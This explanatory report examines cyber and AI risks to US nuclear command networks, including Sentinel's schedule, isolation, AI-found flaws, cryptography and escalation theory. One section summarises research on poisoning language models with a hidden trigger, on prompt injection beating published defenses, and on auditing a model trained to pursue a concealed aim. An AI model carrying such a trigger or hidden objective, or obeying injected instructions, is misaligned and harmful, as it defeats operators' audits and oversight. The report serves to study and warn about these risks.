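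The Air Force also expects the first launch sooner than GAO does. Its February 2026 statement gives 2027, while GAO's snapshot, published a day later, gives March 2028. GAO was summarizing earlier work, so its date may come from an older schedule. In September, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026) reported that crews had assembled an inert missile upright and that 2027 was still the plan. A test flight would reveal little about the command network, since one missile on a test range does not need 24 launch centers or 5,000 miles of cable.

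The larger uncertainties are about money and construction. The Air Force hopes that by the end of 2026 Sentinel will regain Milestone B, the approval for full development that it lost after the cost overrun. GAO's February 2026 snapshot gives the service's estimate of at least $141 billion but describes the actual cost as uncertain. In July 2026 GAO found that Sentinel still had serious cost, schedule and design problems, according to Defense Daily's *GAO*. New cost figures were not ready when Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* appeared. Hadley's *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (2026) reported in mid-October that the service might still have to buy the sites for more than a quarter of its silos.

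### Two missile systems at once

If both schedules hold, Sentinel and Minuteman III will operate side by side from the early 2030s until about 2050. The Air Force had planned to retire Minuteman in 2036. It took the first Minuteman silo out of service in the fall of 2025 and had begun dismantling parts of the old system by September 2026, according to Tolman's *New Sentinel missile system will bring major changes to F.E. Warren* (2026).

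Official opinion on how long Minuteman can last has shifted. In 2021 the head of Strategic Command said there was "no more margin" for keeping it. By September 2025, when GAO published an unclassified study of the transition, Air Force officials were confident that it could serve until 2050. Arms Control Association's *GAO* notes that the same officials listed some unknowns, including small electronic parts in the ground equipment that could degrade to unacceptable levels. Each view suited the Pentagon, which was defending the need for Sentinel in 2021 and explaining its delay in 2025. The warning about the electronics is more useful than either view because it identifies what might fail.

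According to Gebara's testimony, the Air Force is dealing with obsolete parts in Minuteman's ground equipment, communications, cryptographic devices and secondary launch system. It also uses up parts in several test flights a year and will need enough for another two decades of flights. Yet GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (September 2025) found that the service had no plan for managing the risks of the transition. GAO was still recommending one in February 2026.

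While the old and new systems overlap, launch orders will have to reach crews on both. HigherGov mentions a program to connect the Air Force's message network to Sentinel as the new sites open. This will probably require equipment that links old and new formats, much as the new storage in SACCS had to work with a computer designed for floppy disks. Pentagon testers found in 2018 that newer technology added to old military systems had given attackers a way in. Launch communications could therefore be more vulnerable during the overlap than before or after it, though no public test has examined this.

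The overlap has one advantage in that the United States would temporarily have two land-based missile systems that are unlikely to fail from the same internal cause. A flaw in Sentinel's software would probably not exist in Minuteman's, and a worn-out Minuteman part would not stop Sentinel. Both systems would still depend on the same warning satellites, the same president and perhaps the same message network.

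### Is separation enough?

A simple calculation can test the claim that isolation makes up for everything else. If intruders stay out of a system for an average of *U* years at a time, and each one who gets in remains for an average of *D* years, the share of time with an intruder inside is:

*D* / (*U* + *D*)

The figures below are invented. They compare a small isolated system that nobody monitors with a larger connected one.

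| System | Years without an intruder (*U*) | Time to find and remove one (*D*) | Share of time with an intruder inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, isolated, unmonitored | 50 | 10 years | 17 percent |
| Larger, well monitored | 2 | 1 month | 4 percent |
| Larger, poorly monitored | 2 | 1 year | 33 percent |

Intruders enter the larger, newer system far more often than the old one, but with good monitoring it spends less time compromised. On these figures, the new system is safer only if defenders find and remove each intruder within about five months.

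The same formula applies to breakdowns. Suppose a computer runs for an average of two years between failures. If technicians have a spare part and need one day to fit it, the computer is out of service about 0.1 percent of the time. If they need 60 days to find or rebuild the part, it is out of service almost 8 percent of the time, whether or not it is isolated.

The calculation leaves out timing. An intruder who is inside for only a month can do serious harm if a nuclear crisis occurs that month, while one who has been inside an isolated system for ten years may have no way to send it a signal at the chosen moment. Many intruders in a larger network would also never reach anything that carries a warning or an order. The real values of *U* and *D* for American systems are secret, and for an unmonitored system nobody knows *D*.

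Isolation is therefore worth keeping, but it is not enough for a system that has to work for decades. New equipment can also be isolated. The Air Force could run Sentinel on a modern private network with no connection to the internet, and monitor it from inside. It would lose the protection of hardware that attackers don't know well, but keep most of the protection of isolation. Technicians would still have to check every update before bringing it in.

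Whether a modern network belongs in the middle or bottom row of the table depends largely on how fast the Air Force finds and fixes problems. Fixing software should be faster than replacing hardware, but any change to a nuclear system needs thorough testing, and the Air Force took more than three years after GAO's 2016 report to retire its floppy disks.

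## How does artificial intelligence change the exposure?

Artificial intelligence affects nuclear command networks in two ways. Attackers and defenders can use it to find flaws in any software. Armed forces can also build AI into NC3 itself, where an adversary might deceive or tamper with it and staff might trust it too much. There is plenty of evidence from 2026 about AI and ordinary software, but the evidence about AI inside NC3 consists mostly of officials' plans and of experiments on civilian systems.

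### More flaws found than fixed

Researchers and companies recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, published that month by the French technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, a share that has barely changed.

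When the total number of recorded flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number exploited also doubles, here to about 1,400 out of 100,000. But most of the new entries are flaws that were already in the software unnoticed, and defenders can only repair the ones they know about.

Repairs have not kept pace with discovery. The AI company Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). On those figures, about 4 percent have a recorded fix. VulnCheck was criticizing the project, and its count of fixes may be too low, since maintainers can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger.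 Even so, the gap suggests that fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Someone still has to confirm each report, write a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else.

### The cryptography findings

RSA, a common method of encrypting data and signing software, relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into the two primes that produce it. From 2020, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored was 829 bits long, but two people broke that record in September 2026. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with an AI coding agent on 3 September, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with another on 19 September. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. Weis said that many organizations with large numbers of these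 processors could now break 1,024-bit keys.

The agents made a known method cheaper. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how the work grows with the size of the number *N* under the best published method, the number field sieve:

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this estimate, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, which supports Weis's warning. A 2,048-bit number, the usual minimum today, takes more than 30 billion times as much work as the 896-bit one, and better software and more processors will not close that gap.

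A better method might break encryption, so a recent disclosure by Anthropic and OpenAI matters more than the factoring record. The companies had told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, says that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. It also says the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the National Security Agency had wanted them to pause this work, but the companies announced no pause.

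The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure without slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*). If she is right, restricting access will allow time to replace weak ciphers, but perhaps not much.

### What would have to hold for NC3

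Nobody has publicly linked any of the 100,000 flaws to a nuclear command network, or said that the weakened ciphers include those that protect launch orders.

A newly found flaw would matter to a nuclear command network only if the network runs the affected software. Public lists of flaws mostly cover commercial and open-source products, so they contain little about 1970s assembly code but more about the commercial systems that the Air Force is bringing in. To find unlisted flaws with an AI tool, an attacker would need the program itself or equipment that runs it. Design files stolen from a contractor would be more useful to a thief now than a few years ago, because AI can do much of the reading.

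The attacker would also have to reach the flaw across an air gap, and the flaw would have to do something useful once triggered. AI helps less with these steps. It can suggest which supplier to target or write a convincing email to a technician, but it cannot carry a tampered part into a launch control center. The other obstacles Jon Lindsay identifies, such as rehearsing the operation and learning whether it worked, also remain, although an AI tool could help build a realistic model to practice on.

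The cryptography findings have a similar gap. Missile crews check a launch order against sealed codes delivered in advance, and the security of those codes does not depend on factoring being difficult. The ciphers on the communication links are classified. RSA or a similar method is more likely to protect software updates and suppliers' ordinary networks. An attacker who could forge a software maker's signature would not have to break into the company first, as the SolarWinds hackers did, but would still have to get the false update onto an isolated system.

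Secrecy is most at risk, because an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and read it once someone breaks the cipher. A launch code may be worthless once it has been replaced, but the design of a satellite or a missile network stays useful for decades.

Official statements give little sense of how NC3 compares. In autumn 2025 Vice Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to lead US Strategic Command, answered a question about it in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. He wrote that overall confidence in the network's ability to do its job "remains high" and that the military had made "tremendous strides" in its cybersecurity over the previous two years, thanks partly to money from Congress. He also warned that cybersecurity "cannot be an afterthought" in the new systems. Correll wrote this while seeking confirmation and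 before the surge of 2026.

### The cost of slow repairs

A software company can often send customers a repair within days. A repair to a nuclear system takes longer because engineers have to show that it will not block a genuine order or weaken a safeguard, and technicians then have to take it to isolated sites. A result from the mathematics of waiting lines, Little's law, gives the price of that delay. Over the long run:

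*L* = λ*W*

Here λ is the number of flaws that defenders discover each year, *W* is the average time they take to repair one, and *L* is the average number of known flaws still open. Suppose they discover 12 flaws a year and take an average of 1.5 years to repair each one. Each year's discoveries stay open for a combined 12 × 1.5 = 18 years, so on average 18 known flaws are open at any time. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

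| Flaws discovered per year | Average time to repair | Known flaws open on an average day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.5 years | 18 |
| 60 | 1.5 years | 90 |
| 60 | 0.3 years | 18 |

If AI multiplies discoveries by five and repairs take as long as before, the number of open flaws also rises fivefold. Defenders would have to certify each repair in less than four months to bring the number back to 18.

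Little's law assumes that repairs eventually keep up with discoveries, but they might not. If AI found 60 flaws a year and engineers could certify only 20 repairs, the backlog would grow by 40 every year. Certification depends on specialists, test equipment and access to a network with little spare capacity, and none of these increases just because more flaws are reported.

If the number of known flaws in a system rises from 18 to 90, the other 72 were probably there already, so the longer list does not by itself make the system more dangerous. The risk grows if an adversary with similar tools can find the same flaws while the defenders are still certifying the repairs. The list also becomes worth stealing. But many of the flaws may be trivial or lie in parts that no outsider can reach, so a sensible defender would first repair the few that could affect a warning or an order.

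### What defenders can do with the same tools

Defenders can use AI to search for flaws before a system enters service. They have the source code and design documents, which an attacker must steal or reconstruct, and can repeat the search as often as they like. A flaw that programmers fix at this stage never enters the certification queue. This advantage is greatest for new systems such as Sentinel's command network, whose software design was still unsettled in early 2026.

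Engineers can also use formal verification to prove that a program is free of certain faults. They write down precisely what the program must do, then construct a mathematical proof, which a computer checks, that the code always does it. Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, the proof covers all of them. For example, engineers might prove that a message handler never passes on an order whose authentication code is wrong.

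The method used to take too much work for most software. When Klein and colleagues verified seL4, the core of an operating system, in 2009, its roughly 8,700 lines of code took them about 20 person-years. AI systems can now write much of a proof like that, and because a computer checks the proof, nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. The method has also worked on military equipment. In the mid-2010s, engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, rebuilt the software of an unmanned helicopter partly from verified components. A red team given a foothold in one part of the helicopter's computer could not break into the flight controls.

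A proof shows only that a program meets its written requirements. If the designers forget to forbid something, the program may do it and still pass. The proof also assumes that the hardware works, so it would not have prevented the faulty chip at NORAD in 1980 or the loose circuit card in Wyoming in 2010. Old equipment is harder to verify because there may be no complete description of what it is supposed to do.

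Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on timing. AI should make well-funded new software considerably safer if engineers use it before deployment. It helps less with systems already in the field, whose defenders may learn of a flaw on the same day as their opponents but need a year longer to act on it.

### What Strategic Command says it wants

In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that AI would improve nuclear command and control. He cited growing threats, too much sensor data for people to process, and worries about cybersecurity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. He thought AI could give leaders more "decision space", but added that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us."

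TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officers at a 2025 symposium thought AI could help deliver orders quickly and securely, process intelligence, and manage maintenance and logistics. They said that people would always be in the loop, or at least *on* it. A person in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches the machine and can step in, which is a weaker safeguard if events move quickly.

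These statements describe ambitions, and current use is harder to establish. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, behind planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They name NC3 cybersecurity as one area where AI is being introduced. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, seems to describe faster progress, but it covers a wider field, including intelligence, targeting and cyber operations. An intelligence analyst's AI tool, for example, can influence a nuclear decision without being part of NC3.

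The proposed uses carry different risks, which the following table infers from what each one would do.

| Use | What AI would do | Likely harm if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning analysis | Separate real launches from false tracks, spot faulty sensors | A false alarm, or a real attack that it dismissed |
| Planning | Compare options and predict their effects | A poor option that looked good to tired people |
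| Network defense | Notice intruders and find flaws | A missed intruder, or a healthy link cut off by mistake |
| Message handling | Choose routes and check that messages arrive | A late or lost order |

The most developed case is warning analysis. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes software that the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. AI could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans to combine data from satellites, radars and intelligence and look for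 connections that analysts might miss.

Some of these ideas would address real failures, such as the false alarms from the Mount Hebo radar in 1979 and the Soviet satellites in 1983. A program trained on many such errors might have rejected both. It would not have caught the faulty chip that corrupted messages at a later stage in 1980, unless someone had also placed a check there.

Using AI for network defense looks safer because a tool that watches for intruders does not have to handle warnings or orders. Correll told the senators that the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, provides the cyber defenses for NC3, "to include sensing and monitoring". Like any monitoring center, an AI monitor would be an attractive target, and it would become riskier if its operators let it disconnect equipment without their approval.

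In message handling, the codes offer some protection. A program that only chose routes could lose or delay an order, but if it never had access to the codes, it could not invent one that crews would accept. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 essay in the Texas National Security Review, favors a still more modest start and sees benefits in planning and in predictive maintenance, which means estimating when a part will fail so that technicians can replace it first. A wrong estimate would usually waste a spare part, and technicians would have time to notice.

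### What Congress has required

The main law on the subject is section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces it in full as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. Congress wrote that AI could make strategic communications and early warning more secure, make planning more efficient and improve warhead modeling. It also called for particular care that AI does not make the country's most critical weapons easier to compromise.

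The section then states a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three things to protect: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human actions.

Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* calls Section 1638 the first American policy on AI in nuclear command and says it "ensures" that AI will strengthen human decision-making. Encode is a campaign group that helped develop the provision. "Ensures" is too strong, because the operative word in the law is "should", and the section requires no test or report and sets no penalty. AGORA's summary also overstates the law by saying the section "requires" that AI not compromise safeguards.

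Congress's policy statement mentions validating orders, which travel from the president to the crews. It does not also mention the warnings that travel up to the president, and many of the proposed uses of AI involve these warnings. Someone could therefore comply fully with the statement and still give the president a false picture of an attack.

Congress added little about nuclear command the following year. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, an overview of the nuclear provisions in the act signed on 18 December 2025, lists no provisions on AI. The act also contains general rules for military AI, which may apply to NC3 indirectly. It directs the Pentagon to write a policy against threats unique to AI and machine learning, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. LawAI, a legal research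 institute, highlights security requirements for the AI systems that the Pentagon buys and a framework for assessing AI models. If the Pentagon applied these strictly to NC3, they might improve its security more than section 1638, because they concern the equipment and not only the principle.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a firmer rule in its draft defense act for fiscal year 2027, which would categorically forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft act does not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. For military AI and autonomous weapons more broadly, the draft act would require ways for operators to intervene or stop the system, records of how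 the system chose its targets, and a central collection of failures and near misses. It would also require the Pentagon's test office to check such systems against "adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon proposed in 2026 to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

This was still a proposal on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put strong protections in the final act.

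### Poisoned data, hostile inputs and hidden behavior

An AI model learns its behavior from examples, so an attacker who tampers with those examples may be able to change what the model does without altering any code. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* lists this tampering, known as data poisoning, among the dangers of AI in nuclear operations, along with the additional vulnerabilities to cyberattack that AI creates.

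An attacker may need very few malicious documents to poison a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly and colleagues trained models of several sizes on text that included documents designed to make them produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. About 250 of these documents worked on every model, even though the largest was more than 20 times the size of the smallest and was trained on far more clean text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model.

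The hidden behavior in this experiment was harmless, and the largest model was small by the standards of 2026. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. That is easy to imagine for a planning assistant built on a commercial model trained on much of the internet, but it would be much harder for a missile classifier trained only on data from the military's own sensors.

Such a classifier could also fail without an attacker. Nobody has ever recorded a real nuclear missile attack, so its examples of one would have to come from test flights and simulations. A program trained on simulated attacks might well have classified the simulated attack on NORAD's screens in 1979 as real, with high confidence.

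An attacker who cannot touch the training data may still control what the finished model reads. Language models have trouble distinguishing information from instructions, so a sentence hidden in a document can redirect a model asked only to summarize it, an attack called prompt injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against this and similar attacks. Most of the defenses had stopped nearly every attack in their designers' own tests. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, they got past most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time.

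The result matters most for planning and intelligence tools, which read reports, intercepted messages and other text that an adversary may have written. It transfers less directly to radar and infrared data, though researchers have fooled image classifiers with small changes to a picture for more than a decade. The researchers who obtained this result could also try repeatedly and see the outcome of each attempt. An adversary facing a classified system would seldom get that chance unless it had a copy of the model or the system used a commercial model that anyone can query.

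The model itself may already be compromised when it is delivered, which would be a supply-chain attack on software that nobody can read line by line. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only put questions to the model as an ordinary customer does, failed.

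Such an audit is encouraging only for a buyer who can inspect everything, so the Pentagon would need unusual access to a supplier's model and data before relying on one. The successful teams also knew that they were looking for something, and the model's concealed aim affected its answers in many situations. A model that misbehaved only when it saw one secret phrase would be harder to catch, for the same reason that ordinary tests miss a hidden circuit in a chip.

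Testing each component would not show how they behave together. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis, and that wargames and exercises are crucial but insufficient. It concludes that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle, which calls for holding back when a mistake could be catastrophic.

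### Is a human in the loop enough?

American policy relies on a person to stop such errors from ending in a launch. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step.

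The rule keeps a model's wrong answer from directly causing a launch, and it preserves the codes and keys that require several people to act. But AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand the launch decision to a machine anyway. If so, a ban removes only a small part of the danger. An article in War on the Rocks likewise says that avoiding a "Skynet" scenario, in which AI takes control of the weapons, "does little to reduce the real risks of unintended nuclear launches".

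In the September 2026 article, Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative considers human authority important but insufficient, because AI may already have shaped what the human knows. It could influence how leaders detect threats, interpret warnings, judge an adversary's intentions and compare options. She asks what meaningful control amounts to if leaders rely on AI-produced assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that they need it to keep up. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) had already argued that the main international efforts on military AI neglect these decision-support systems.

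The 2022 review partly addresses her point because it covers actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out. But its wording would still allow a human to approve an AI summary without being able to check it. Section 1638 is narrower than the review.

Researchers can measure how well people check a machine. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and let them consult a language model's advice. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent on diagnosis, against 85 percent for the others. All 44 doctors had taken a course on using AI, so knowing that a model can be wrong did not fully protect them.

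Forty-four doctors are a small sample, and missile warning officers work in teams, follow procedures designed to catch false alarms, and have a good record. But AI might remove the reasons for doubt that people had when they caught the errors of 1979, 1980 and 1983. In 1983 Petrov distrusted his new satellite system, and in 1980 the officers' screens showed conflicting information. If a program merged all the sensor data into one clear picture before anyone saw it, officers might never see such discrepancies. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned that combining data this way may create "false confidence" in what leaders think they know.

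A more accurate warning system could be more dangerous if its staff trusted it too much. Suppose, using invented figures, that the present system produces ten serious false alarms a year, and the staff, used to them, wrongly accept one in 1,000. They would then accept 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 false alarms a year, or one a century. Now suppose AI cuts the false alarms to one a year, but the staff come to trust the system and accept one in 20. They would then accept 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years, which is five times as often. The AI system would be safer only if the staff accepted fewer than one false alarm in 100.

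Supporters can answer that AI might also improve the judgment of nuclear warning crews. A program that pointed out a failing sensor would give crews a reason to doubt an alarm, and one that showed its uncertainty would encourage them to question its output. Nobody has published measurements that would settle whether crews' judgment improves.

Agahi thinks AI could improve detection and verification but may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether a launch is a genuine threat. She points to the 2026 war against Iran, in which the US military used AI to analyze intelligence and identify possible targets. A strike on 28 February hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. Agahi cites it as a warning against acting on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. How much the strike reveals about AI depends on what the software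 contributed, since an old map or a careless analyst can cause the same error, but her advice to check the intelligence applies either way.

The two sides also disagree about whether AI would give leaders more time to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* suggests that faster processing of satellite and radar data could do so, which is also what Cotton meant by decision space. Williams fears that AI will shorten the time instead. Both could happen, because the software does not determine how the saved time is used. If a program saves two minutes of analysis, the president might spend them questioning the warning, or the staff might ask for a decision two minutes earlier. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* argued that human launch authority will mean something only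 if governments turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. A rule about who gets the saved minutes would be one such safeguard.

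## Could a cyber weakness lead to nuclear use?

As far as anyone knows, no cyber attack has ever led a state to use nuclear weapons. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider called this good news in *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview. It also means that researchers have no cases to study, so they have to reason from theories about how wars start, the record of ordinary cyber operations, and games in which people play national leaders. In the largest such game, players who learned that their own nuclear network was weak mostly became more cautious, while players who held a cyber weapon against the enemy's network became bolder.

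### Three paths

Schneider distinguishes deliberate, inadvertent and accidental nuclear use by what leaders intend.

A government uses nuclear weapons deliberately as part of a strategy, when its leaders expect to gain something or avoid defeat. For much of the Cold War, the United States expected to need nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. North Korea, whose conventional forces are weaker than its enemies', has a similar reason to use its nuclear weapons early.

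Inadvertent use also results from a decision, but one that nobody planned before the fighting started. For example, a conventional attack could damage a radar that also watches for nuclear missiles, and leaders could misread the damage and conclude that they must fire nuclear weapons. Accidental use involves no such decision and might result from a misunderstood order or a failed safety device.

A launch in response to a false warning, such as those of 1979 and 1980, is hard to classify as either inadvertent or accidental. The president would have decided to launch, as in inadvertent use, but an equipment fault would have caused that decision, as in an accident. In the interview, Schneider classed a similar mistake, shooting down an airliner after taking it for an enemy aircraft, as an accident. She also said that wars have mostly come from deliberate escalation, and that there are very few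 examples of inadvertent or accidental escalation.

### An advantage that has to stay secret

A nuclear arsenal deters best when the enemy can see it. Gartzke and Lindsay point out in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016) that the Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square and let foreign satellites photograph its bases. It lost little by doing so, because no defense could stop every missile.

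A state that has an exploit, meaning a working method of using a weakness in a system, against an enemy's nuclear network cannot easily threaten to use it. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. A specific threat could reveal the exploit, which loses most of its value once the enemy learns of it. Stuxnet cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A vague threat is hard to believe because any state could make the same threat as a bluff.

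This matters because wars often begin when two sides disagree about who would win. If they agreed, they could settle on terms that reflected the likely result and avoid the cost of fighting. Suppose, with invented figures, that two states dispute territory worth 100 points to each. Both think they have an even chance of winning a war that would cost each side 30 points. Each then expects a war to leave it with:

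0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20

Any division of the territory that gives both sides more than 20 points is better for both than fighting. Suppose one state secretly acquires an exploit that it expects to block most of the enemy's retaliation. It estimates its chance of winning at 95 percent and its losses from fighting at 5 points, so it expects to gain 0.95 × 100 − 5 = 90 points from a war. Its opponent doesn't know about the exploit, so it still demands at least 20. Together they want at least 110 points, but there are only 100 to divide.

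If the opponent knew about the exploit but could not fix the weakness, it would expect to lose 25 points in a war and would accept a poor deal. But the state with the exploit won't risk revealing it, because the opponent would probably fix the weakness.

The loss from a nuclear war would be far greater than 30 points, and most governments would give up the territory if they were certain that the alternative was such a war. The danger is that the opponent is not certain and mistakes the other state's determination for a bluff, because it assumes that nobody would risk nuclear retaliation.

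Gartzke and Lindsay work out what might happen in a crisis, depending on whether someone has broken into a nuclear network and what the target knows.

| What the target knows | Nobody has broken in | Someone has broken in |
|---|---|---|
| It detects nothing | Deterrence holds | High risk of war |
| It detects an intrusion it cannot remove | The enemy can bluff, or the target may strike early | The enemy can extract concessions, or the target may strike early |
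| It detects an intrusion and believes it has removed it | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

Gartzke and Lindsay consider an undetected break-in more dangerous than a detected one. They accept that a government that finds an intruder might fire its weapons while it still can, which had been other writers' main worry. But finding the intruder might also persuade the government to compromise, whereas a government unaware of the break-in has no reason to back down. They think the risk is greatest between a strong cyber power and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea.

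There is some evidence that governments have wanted this kind of advantage. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents, allegedly from a source in NATO, about an American program called CANOPY WING. The program included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to replace real commands with false ones. Gartzke and Lindsay acknowledge that the details are sketchy.

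Their argument requires a leader who trusts the exploit. If the state in the example put its chance of winning at 60 percent and its losses at 25 points, it would expect a net gain of 35 points from a war, which would still leave plenty of room for a deal. Given how difficult Lindsay considers such operations, a well-informed leader should have doubts, though an overconfident one might not. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that these operations slightly raise the risk of nuclear war. They consider that risk tiny but worth attention because of the damage such a war would do.

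Governments may have good reasons to accept that risk. In *Digital Strangelove*, Lindsay writes that it may be reasonable, or even desirable, to have cyber options for limiting damage if deterrence fails. He wants leaders to weigh that benefit against the chance that these options will cause deterrence to fail.

### Shared systems and mistaken motives

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment is more concerned about attacks that the target notices but misunderstands. His argument depends on entanglement, the use of the same systems for nuclear and conventional missions. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), he warned that nonnuclear weapons could increasingly threaten these shared systems, even those in space or far from the likely fighting.

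A country in a conventional war has good military reasons to attack the satellites, radars and transmitters that direct the enemy's conventional forces. If that equipment also carries nuclear warnings or orders, the attack weakens the enemy's nuclear command as a side effect. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) calls these "incidental attacks" and expects them to become more likely and more serious. Weapons that can reach command systems are improving, and China, Russia and the United States are all developing plans for conventional war that include attacking such systems. The United States also relies more on shared equipment than it used to, and has fewer backups because of cost-cutting after the Cold War.

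New weapons can make more equipment a target in a conventional war. Early-warning satellites would probably be the best existing way to detect the launch of a long-range hypersonic glider. If the United States deployed such gliders with conventional warheads, Russia's nuclear warning satellites would also help Russia defend against conventional attack, which would give the United States a new reason to disable them.

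A country under attack might conclude that the enemy was about to destroy its nuclear forces and that it had to use them first. Acton considers this fear already acute in China and Russia. The United States is more confident that its forces would survive, but it could misread an attack on its warning satellites. Those satellites also supply data to its missile defenses, so American officials might think that Russia was disabling the defenses before a nuclear strike. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review threatened possible nuclear retaliation for nonnuclear attacks on command and warning systems. Acton calls that threat disproportionate and says that adversaries may dismiss it as bluster.

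*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes three further mistakes that cyber operations make possible. A government might mistake spying for sabotage, because a hacker can use the same weakness for either and investigators need time to work out the malware's purpose. Malware aimed at a conventional network might spread to a nuclear one. Or a government might blame its opponent in the crisis for something a third party did.

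Something like the last mistake has already happened, though not with nuclear systems. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, said the government assumed Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

Acton's argument depends more on how secure leaders believe their networks are than on how secure they actually are, and Russian experts disagree about how vulnerable the networks are. Three of them, including a former general in Russia's missile forces, wrote that the command systems were isolated, well protected and probably not vulnerable to cyber attack. Another influential Russian scholar, Sergey Rogov, called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new nonnuclear threats because they might paralyze the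 whole command system. Acton considers total paralysis fanciful and thinks a cyber attack would at best act as a "pause button" that delayed a launch.

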